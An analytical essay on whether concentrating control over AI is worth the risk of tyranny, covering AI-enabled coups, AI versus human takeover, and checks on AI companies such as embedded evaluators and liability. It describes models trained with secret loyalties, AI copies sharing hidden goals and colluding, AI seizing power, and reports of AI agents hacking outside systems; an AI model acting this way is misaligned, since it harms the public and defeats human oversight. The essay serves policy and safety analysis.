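If a safety regulator starts serving the industry it regulates, voters can still elect a government that will replace it. Some people who worry about AI fear something harder to undo, which is that a small group in control of the technology could make itself impossible to remove. Their case against concentration runs:

1. People should try to prevent any AI catastrophe that would be terrible and hard to reverse, even if they can't say how likely it is.
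2. A tyranny that might last for centuries would be such a catastrophe.
3. Concentrating control over AI makes such a tyranny more likely.
4. Therefore, people who want to concentrate control to prevent one catastrophe must count the added risk of tyranny as a cost.

This is a consistency argument, because anyone who accepts the first premise about runaway AI or engineered plagues has no good reason to reject it about dictators. But someone could accept all four lines and still favour concentration if they had compared the two risks and found tyranny the smaller one.

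Many people who warn about AI already accept most of this. Fear of a dictatorship helped turn OpenAI's founders against one another in 2017, and in its charter the next year the company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worried that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

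The same essay urges democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He would require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, but if he is right about the gap, nobody outside the coalition could enforce that requirement.

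Bryan Caplan, the economist whose case for less democracy Estlund answered, made an early version of the consistency argument without relying on AI. On Econlib in 2005, he identified succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and their successors then gave up the worst of their methods. A regime could try to raise more loyal successors by cutting them off from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer rivals. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals to fall behind.

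On Econlib in 2008, Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting a thousand more. He thought people who turned to world government to prevent other global catastrophes could bring about this greater one. If the risk is the same in every century, his estimate is small, at about half a per cent per century. But he was writing before anyone could build an AI that might keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. A regime with AI scientists would also have less need to let its future leaders study abroad.

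*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rates the problem below the charity's highest priorities because a lasting tyranny would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. If the chance of dominance is 10 per cent, and the chances of then crushing all opposition and then surviving the founder's death are 30 per cent each, the chance of all three is 0.9 per cent. But these steps may not be independent. If the AI that gave the regime dominance also raised the other two chances to 80 per cent each, the chance of all three would be 6.4 per cent.

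### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and it was over within about six hours.

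Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. But a ruler has to stop if enough people refuse, and every ruler so far has had to worry about this.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove this limit. They expect AI that is more capable than people to let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could become possible.

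The most direct way to concentrate control with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. A president with a robot army and an AI civil service would not need to persuade generals or officials to carry out an order. Amodei has the same fear about fully automated drones, which he thinks could carry out unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse.

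The people who build AI could also give it secret loyalties. Suppose a company's chief executive has a few engineers train a model to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. The model passes the army's security tests, the army installs it in thousands of machines, and the machines later act on his orders. He could then seize power without holding any public office.

Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. A group whose systems were far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy could build up its power until it was ready to act. This is more likely if AI research is automated, because the leading developer could then quickly gain a large lead over its rivals.

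A small plot is also much easier to keep secret. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99 per cent if the plot needs 100 people, but about 14 per cent if it needs three.

Companies depend on their staff too. Altman got his job back in 2023 after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff could have used the same power against him. That power is shrinking, since AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. If AI could do everything the staff did, a chief executive would have little to fear from a walkout.

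Armies still consist mostly of people, so a coup of the first kind is some way off. A plotter would also face foreign governments and rival companies with their own AI, and taking over one country falls far short of ruling the world indefinitely. These are good reasons to think that a lasting global tyranny is unlikely in the next few years. They are also reasons to keep several independent holders of advanced AI, because concentration removes the rivals who would resist a plotter.

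### AI that does what its owner wants

Much safety research aims to make AI reliably follow instructions, which is the best protection against AI that pursues goals of its own. But an AI that reliably follows its owner's instructions will also follow bad ones. A general who used unreliable AI to stage a coup might fail because the system misunderstood him, refused, or exposed the plot. If researchers make AI dependable, they remove those risks for him as well as for everyone else.

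A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, writes that people would learn from a successful coup of this kind that AI can take over a country and that it handed the power straight back to the person who told it to. In a narrow technical sense, alignment would have worked.

Researchers still have reason to make AI reliable, because an AI that is capable enough to seize a country may seize it for itself if nobody can control it. How much safety research helps a would-be dictator also depends on what the research does. Better methods for detecting hidden goals in a model would also expose secret loyalties, whereas a method for making a model obey one person in all circumstances would mainly help that person. The aim "keep AI under human control" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify how many humans have to agree before the AI acts.

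### Power-seeking and the backlash against it

Concern about AI can also concentrate power more gradually, without anyone planning a coup. Ngo, then working at OpenAI, made three claims about this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in 2024.

Ngo first claims that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, more so than most other advocacy groups. Its members try to raise a lot of money, gain influence in governments and companies, shape the values of AI systems, and keep some research and model weights secret. They also prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their concern. He doesn't accuse them of selfishness, and says nobody can achieve anything without seeking some power.

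He gives three reasons why this community does it more. Its members judge actions by their consequences, and power is useful for almost any goal. Many think that somebody needs a central plan because the rest of the world will act too late. And the community has focused on a fairly narrow elite with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks are abstract.

The second claim is that the world has strong defences against people who seek power, whatever their motives. Ngo's examples include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, anger at companies that don't release their models, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. People often invent good reasons for a grab for power after the fact, so it is sensible to give more weight to who would gain power than to the reasons offered.

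An old idea, common in discussions around MIRI, is that a small team might build an AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Supporters said this was very different from taking over governments. Ngo replied that a group able to enforce such a ban would be close to having the power to take over governments anyway, and outsiders could not verify that it would stop at the ban.

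Ngo's third claim is that power-seeking strategies will have increasingly varied results. People who took AI seriously early can turn their money and contacts into far more influence if AI keeps growing in importance. But as others notice how valuable control over AI is, more of the people who are best at winning power will compete for it. Someone who seeks power for the sake of safety may gain a great deal of influence, or may build something valuable and lose it to a more skilled rival.

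These claims lead to the loop Ngo thinks may matter most in practice. It starts when someone decides it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Other people could then ruin the plan by being unreasonable, so the planner tries to control them. They resist, which makes the planner more worried, so the planner seeks more control and meets more resistance. Each round seems to confirm that others can't be trusted, although the planner's own behaviour caused much of the resistance. Ngo thinks nobody should reason like this except perhaps the president of the United States.

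Ngo would rather see people make contributions that work if others cooperate. He recommends more work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and keeping power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks that whether decision-makers worry about AI today will matter less over time, because the danger will become obvious to everyone, and that their ability to handle a confusing crisis will matter more. One reader objected that people who miss a serious danger are probably less competent in general. Ngo answered that people who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously are often bad at acting in fast-moving situations. His answer undermines the claim that worried people should be in charge because they will take greater care.

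Some early readers replied that Ngo had picked the wrong target. They said that OpenAI, his employer, was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and that much of what he called power-seeking consisted of attempts to stop companies like it. Others pointed out that asking a government to restrict AI gives hardly any power to the person asking. Ngo then added a note to the post acknowledging that AI companies seek power too, and saying he had left them out because people already expect it of them. He also thought that many proposed regulations would have safety specialists decide which models were acceptable.

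The readers were largely right about scale. A campaign group may help write a rule, but a frontier company owns the models and computers that any coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would depend on. Still, society's defences also react to campaigners, and a campaigner who ignores those defences may lose the argument even with a good policy.

A later reviewer scored the post zero for a different reason. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought AI would have become a partisan issue in the United States anyway once voters cared about it, because Americans have sorted themselves into hostile camps. On this view, campaigners cannot avoid the backlash by being more cooperative and have to choose between attracting attention and avoiding polarisation.

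Events since then support parts of both views. Opponents of AI regulation have raised well over $100 million for elections, which looks like the backlash Ngo described. But most of the money came from people with a stake in AI, who would probably have fought costly rules however modestly campaigners behaved. Democrats worry more than Republicans, but majorities of both told AP-NORC in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. Polarisation is therefore less complete so far than the reviewer expected, and cooperative campaigners may still have something to protect.

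### Losing control to AI instead

People who favour concentration can accept everything above and still answer that human tyranny is the smaller danger. They may think AI is more likely than any dictator to seize power, or would do worse things with that power. And if any careless developer could lose control of a superintelligence, spreading the technology makes that more likely.

MIRI holds the strongest version of this view in *The Problem*. It expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If MIRI is right, a would-be tyrant who used such a system would die along with everyone else, and there is no point in arguing about who should own superintelligence.

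This is a better argument for concentrating the power to stop others from building superintelligence than for giving superintelligence to a few trusted people, since MIRI wants nobody to build it. MIRI's proposed off switch would confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored places and set up a chain of command for shutting it down. Whoever ran the system would have great power over an important industry, though less than someone who owned a superintelligence.

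A critic who commented on the essay took the danger seriously but was less sure of it, putting the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. He thought the world might have several years with AI roughly as capable as people, in which researchers could study it and use it to make later systems safer. On his estimate, people keep control about two times in three, and in those cases it matters a great deal which people have it. So the consistency argument becomes more important as AI safety improves.

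Opponents of centralisation often reply that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, much as firms, courts and police forces do in human society. If one company's AI planned a coup, it would have to defeat every other company's AI, as well as governments that specialise in preventing coups. People could also have their own AI advisers and drop any that deceived them.

This is plausible while people can still judge what the systems do, but it has two weaknesses. If most of the systems are copies of a few models, they may share the same hidden goals and work together. And two AI advisers might agree on every prediction checkable within three months but disagree about what a policy will do in five years, and a person who knows much less than either of them can't tell which to believe. Wide distribution is therefore a better defence against a human dictator than against AI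 systems that have turned against humanity.

People also disagree about whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Forethought adds that the world rewards people for behaving badly more than developers reward AI for doing so, but concedes that training AI to do profitable work on its own could make it less nice.

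However, a person or AI that seized the world would probably not be typical. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* acknowledges that this could reverse the comparison. Suppose that people score 0 on average for niceness, with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI systems score 1 on average, with a larger standard deviation of 3 because we know so little about what they will value. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would score about −2.4 on average and the AI systems about −3.6. An AI takeover would then be worse on average than a human one, even though AI systems are nicer in general.

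In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter recalled that several people had considered the question years earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The commenter also noted that readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse on average". A human tyrant would at least want some people to exist, and might have friends or children whose happiness he cared about. But he could also be cruel in ways that an indifferent AI would have no reason to be.

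The two dangers are also connected. The comment on the coups paper points out that someone who uses AI to seize a country must give the AI enormous power, and can't let many people supervise it because they would discover the plot. If the AI has goals of its own, this gives it an ideal opportunity to pursue them, so an attempted human takeover could turn into an AI takeover.

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, warned that centralising power over AI for the sake of safety might itself set the stage for an AI takeover. He did not explain how, but one possibility is that an AI that gained control of a single world authority would have no rivals left to defeat. He compared this with environmentalists, who he said made climate change worse by helping to block nuclear power. He told his audience to discount such claims by about a fifth. Even a much larger discount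 would leave a serious problem for anyone who assumes that putting AI under one authority is the cautious choice.

### Weighing misuse against seizure

Concentration pays only if it prevents more harm from misuse than it adds through abuse by those who keep control. Let *m* be the fall in the yearly chance of a disaster through misuse, *s* the rise in the yearly chance that somebody uses AI to seize power, and *k* the number of times worse a seizure would be than the disaster. Concentrating control is worth it only if

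*ks* < *m*.

If each holder has a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a disaster, cutting the number of independent holders from thirty to three lowers the total yearly risk from 26 per cent to 3 per cent. If a seizure of power would be as bad as the disaster, the cut is worthwhile as long as it raises the yearly chance of a seizure by less than about 23 percentage points. If each holder's risk is only 0.1 per cent, that limit falls to about 2.7 points.

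Breaking the change into steps shows that the first cuts do most of the good.

| Change in the number of holders | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of seizure, if each holder's risk is 1% | The same, if each holder's risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 to 10 | 16.5 points | 2.0 points |
| From 10 to 3 | 6.6 points | 0.7 points |
| From 3 to 1 | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |

Going from three holders to one prevents the least misuse, and it probably adds the most risk of seizure because it removes the last rivals who could resist. So even someone very worried about misuse has a much better case for a few holders than for one. This assumes that the few are independent. Three companies that need the same government's permission to operate might all give in to it at once.

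The table also shows that if each holder is ten times safer, the benefit of going from thirty holders to three falls by almost nine-tenths. A developer that finds a reliable way to block dangerous uses therefore has a weaker case for limiting the model to a few customers.

The severity of each outcome matters just as much. If a seizure would be ten times as bad as the disaster, the limits of 23 and 2.7 points fall to 2.3 and 0.27. That ratio might be reasonable if the misuse were a hacking attack that cost billions of dollars and the seizure led to a permanent tyranny. If the misuse were an engineered plague that killed most of humanity and the seizure were a coup that lasted ten years, *k* would be far below 1 and concentration would look much better.

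Nobody knows what numbers to use, partly because experience builds up slowly. Suppose thirty holders use a dangerous model for a year and nothing terrible happens. If each had a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster that year, there would still have been a 74 per cent chance of no disaster. Ruling out a 1 per cent annual risk per holder with 95 per cent confidence would take about ten years without a disaster, and ruling out 0.1 per cent would take about a hundred. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so much of the record would be out of date by then.

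Data on past coups don't help much either, because they come from a time when every plotter needed soldiers. Expert guesses are hard to combine, since Caplan's 5 per cent is for a world tyranny within a thousand years and Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent is for AI killing everyone within ten years. How bad each outcome would be is partly a question of values. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces 80,000 Hours' guide to extreme power concentration, acknowledges this. Its author had found little existing work on the problem and was moved mainly by common sense and by a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which the post calls "very woolly".

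Small changes in these guesses reverse the answer. Suppose the two harms are equally severe, and two people agree that cutting thirty holders to three adds 5 points to the risk of seizure. The one who puts each holder's risk at 1 per cent should favour the cut, while the one who puts it at 0.1 per cent should oppose it. Both could be frightened of AI, so that fear cannot settle whether to concentrate control over it. Anyone who proposes concentrating control should state roughly what they assume about both risks.

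When the numbers are this uncertain, it makes sense to favour reversible steps. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview were fairly easy to reverse. Merging every frontier developer into one national project would be much harder to undo, because the separate companies would lose their staff, their computers and their ability to compete. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is just as permanent, so uncertainty doesn't justify that either.

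## Checks on those who hold control

A company that warns of a danger, chooses the remedy and then decides whether it has followed that remedy is judging its own case. English judges objected to a similar arrangement in 1610. The College of Physicians, which decided who could practise medicine in London, had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, for practising without its licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke ruled in Bonham's favour, partly because the College kept half of every fine. Its members may have known more about medicine than anyone else in London, but they gained money from each guilty verdict.

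Later courts found ways to limit such power while still taking the danger behind it seriously. In 1958 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a Bavarian law that allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the area needed one and existing pharmacies would not lose too much business. Bavaria argued that too many pharmacies would run short of money and sell drugs carelessly. The court accepted that public health could justify restrictions on trade, but it struck down this one because officials could protect patients without keeping new pharmacists out, for example by regulating how all pharmacies made and sold drugs.

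Courts in many countries now use this kind of reasoning, called proportionality, to judge laws that limit people's rights. They ask whether a law has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the cost. For AI, nobody can weigh benefit against cost with much confidence, but the other questions are easier. Adding two common safeguards on emergency powers, outside review and an expiry date, gives a five-part test for any proposal to concentrate control:

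1. Is there evidence of the danger that outsiders can check?
2. Does the measure reduce the danger?
3. Would a less concentrating measure do as well?
4. Can outsiders inspect the holder of the power and overrule it?
5. Does the power lapse unless somebody else renews it?

Evidence must be public to justify concentrating control, because otherwise the public would have to trust whoever wants that control. The Commerce Department published no evidence when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, so its order would have failed this standard even if the officials were right about the danger.

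If a power has an expiry date, whoever holds it must keep making the case for it. In 2001 the US Congress gave the FBI wider, time-limited powers to demand business records, then renewed them several times before letting them lapse in March 2020. That is a long time for a temporary measure, but without the time limit the powers would probably still exist.

### Amodei's proposals from June to November

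Before 2026, Amodei mostly asked for laws that would make developers disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. He feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the main dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary policy, where most of the compliance work could go into meeting a fixed list of requirements that left out some of the biggest risks.

By June Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A public agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse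 a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he turned to the speed of development. He was also worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposed three steps:

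1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trained its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.
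3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. By November, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

His November essay outlined a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

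1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside organisations would test models, with power to block internal training as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
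5. A model that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety could not go into training or use.

The power to block training is the largest change from June. A model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did, so a check at release may come too late. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

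Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. It delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable.

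| Proposal | Building | Access | Rules | Judging compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Companies | Companies, unless the government blocks a release | Government | A public agency or authorised private testers |
| September | Companies, at an agreed pace | Companies | Companies in democracies, with government support | Embedded evaluators, who can report but not stop anything |
| November, proposed law | Companies, unless a test or threshold blocks training | Companies, unless a test or threshold blocks release | Congress, with states free to add rules | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
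| November, voluntary steps | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside evaluators reporting |

The proposed law would move much of the control away from the companies, but only the voluntary steps are in force. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes, and it also decides when they have worked. In Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei says he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

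Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described the gap between that and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

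Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away. In that case, the voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits in the legal proposal would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delays could be shorter, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits. The legal proposal is therefore a serious attempt to gain time, while the voluntary version is mostly a trial of how such a rule would work.

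### Inspectors without legal force

Karpf's critique, written after the September essay, mainly targets the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks have these supervisors only because the government requires them, and that they are effective because regulators can impose huge fines. Anthropic, by contrast, can ask its evaluators to leave.

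Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory. But supervisors may not use the legal power they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve could have forced the bank to act on them much sooner.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and top engineers can earn far more. Evaluators who earned similar salaries would probably depend on money from the industry's backers. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, the best would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and the rest would be much less capable than the people they were checking. He expects the result to resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud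 it failed to stop.

The comparison suggests that compulsory inspection does little good if the company can hire a friendly inspector. This differs slightly from his own conclusion, which blames the absence of government enforcement. American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, but Enron could choose its auditor, and Andersen earned about as much from selling it other services as from auditing it.

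Experimental evidence supports this. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a trial in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

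A government could do the same for AI by charging frontier companies a fee and having a public body hire and assign the evaluators. The main federal supervisor of national banks already gets its funding largely from fees on those banks, which cannot pick their examiners. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would slow the revolving door that worries Karpf, though it would not close the gap in pay.

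His last objection is that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt practices it already has. The objection fits some proposals better than others. A company with a large safety team could more easily meet thresholds that tie capability to safety. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would hurt the leader most, since a rival two months behind could use a 90-day wait to catch up. The delay in training didn't obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have thought caution would ruin the company.

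### Whether METR is independent

Anthropic chose METR as its embedded evaluator. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges thinks presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

AI safety is a small field, as Karpf points out, and people move between the companies and the organisations that assess them. Joe Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR weeks before Amodei proposed the arrangement. A former employee knows where to look for problems but may find it hard to criticise old colleagues. Some in the field do criticise Anthropic, however. Nolan reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

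METR's own findings are better evidence. On 5 November, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published an assessment based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's appeals to slow down. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

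An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published this criticism just before a record share sale, so Gyges seems to have been too pessimistic about METR's willingness to criticise its host. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public cannot check it.

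METR also had no power to act on what it found. Within a week, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research, and at the end of the month it announced the 14-day wait. METR's report may have encouraged both decisions. Anthropic said it had based the first decision on what it expected from future models, so outsiders cannot tell how much METR influenced it. METR's independence will face a harder test if it ever wants to publish something that would stop a profitable launch.

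### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed on 29 September depends even more on their goodwill. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

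On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI's staff noticed the danger in time, but the executives were free to ignore them. More layers of internal control would have helped only if one of them had the authority to overrule the executives.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions the possibility of future laws or regulations. Its main value so far is that six companies have publicly accepted outside evaluation in principle, which will make it harder for them to oppose a law requiring it.

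### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

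Without licensing, outside tests could lose much of their benefit. Suppose a developer can choose among five evaluators, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer needs only one favourable report and can discard the others, a dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.8^5). If a public body assigns a single evaluator, the chance is 20 per cent.

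The advantage of going to court is that an independent judge would see the government's evidence and could reject a political attack on a company, which nobody could do quickly when the Commerce Department acted in June. But under the draft bill, the government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, so a model would probably go on sale even if tests left a 30 per cent chance that it could help someone make a biological weapon. An aircraft maker, by contrast, would have to prove that its design was safe before anyone could fly in it.

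The draft was weaker than Amodei's June essay, in which he asked the government to authorise and inspect private testers. This gives some support to Karpf's warning that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they got in its way. After the criticism, however, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The November essay then called for licensed testers and said that states should mostly be free to go further. The next version of the bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than either essay, because a bill can become law.

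### Liability and consumer protection

Some critics would rather use existing laws. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has often treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. It might therefore be able to enforce some of the companies' voluntary safety commitments, though this is harder when a company calls a commitment an experiment.

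People who suffer harm can also sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Liability spreads control widely, because any injured person can bring a case and no agency has to approve products in advance. It works well for frequent, moderate harms but gives companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its maker is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on removing the danger,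 even though society would benefit greatly. Liability would also fail if the catastrophe killed so many people that nobody was left to bring a case.

### A publicly funded research commons

Asawa and Gonzalez argue that regulation will fail while the expertise stays inside the frontier AI companies. Neither courts nor inspectors can fix this problem alone. A regulator needs people who understand the models and don't work for the companies that make them. A publicly funded research commons, with shared computers, data and models, could train such people and let them test the companies' warnings for themselves.

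Some small public efforts to provide computing for AI already exist. The US National Science Foundation and its partners launched a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing and AI models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Neither was meant to match a frontier company's resources.

A commons could study open-weight models without anyone's permission, but these trail the frontier by perhaps six to nine months. Researchers could still use them to develop better tests, but not to decide whether a new model is safe to release. To study the newest models, they would need access from the companies, which a law might have to require. If the commons trained its own frontier models instead, it would join the race and could lose control of one of them.

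Its greatest benefit would be that more people could contradict both the companies and the government. For example, researchers with their own computers could have tested Anthropic's claim that open models found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

### Three arrangements under the test

| Question | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | White House accord | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that outsiders can check? | Partly | Partly | Yes, but usually after the harm |
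| Does it reduce the danger? | Probably a little | Unproven | Yes for ordinary harms, little for catastrophes |
| Would a less concentrating measure do as well? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders inspect and overrule the holder? | They can inspect but not overrule | No | Yes, through the courts |
| Does the power lapse unless renewed? | No | No | Yes, when the case ends |

For both the evaluators and the accord, the evidence that AI agents can attack computer networks is public and strong. The evidence that AI research is speeding up matters more for the worst dangers, but Anthropic has redacted much of it.

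METR's work probably makes Anthropic a little safer, because staff who expect an outsider to read their records have a reason to be careful. But evaluators appointed by a public body could do the same job and would leave Anthropic with less control. They could also replace the boards that judge compliance under the accord. Liability scores best on everything except preventing a catastrophe, the harm people usually cite when they argue for concentrating control.

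Under both voluntary arrangements, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and a company can abandon the accord at any time, but the power to build and release models has no time limit. A sound arrangement would give inspectors permanent access and put a time limit on permission to do something dangerous.

A law along the lines of Amodei's November essay could correct most of this. For example, a publicly appointed evaluator could halt a training run or release for 30 days, and only a court could extend the halt. That would be fast enough for many emergencies, and neither the company nor the evaluator would have the final say. If a company released ten models a year and the evaluator wrongly halted one in twenty, false alarms would cause an average of 15 days of delay a year across all ten, which the company would find annoying but could easily survive.

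The government would need checks too, since it wants to use the same models itself. In June, Amodei suggested that a court or legal review panel could hold an off switch for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law should ban their use against people within the country. He also proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. This would be hard to enforce when the best models are secret, but without a similar rule, a company or citizen who challenged a decision about AI safety might face a much better-equipped opponent in court.
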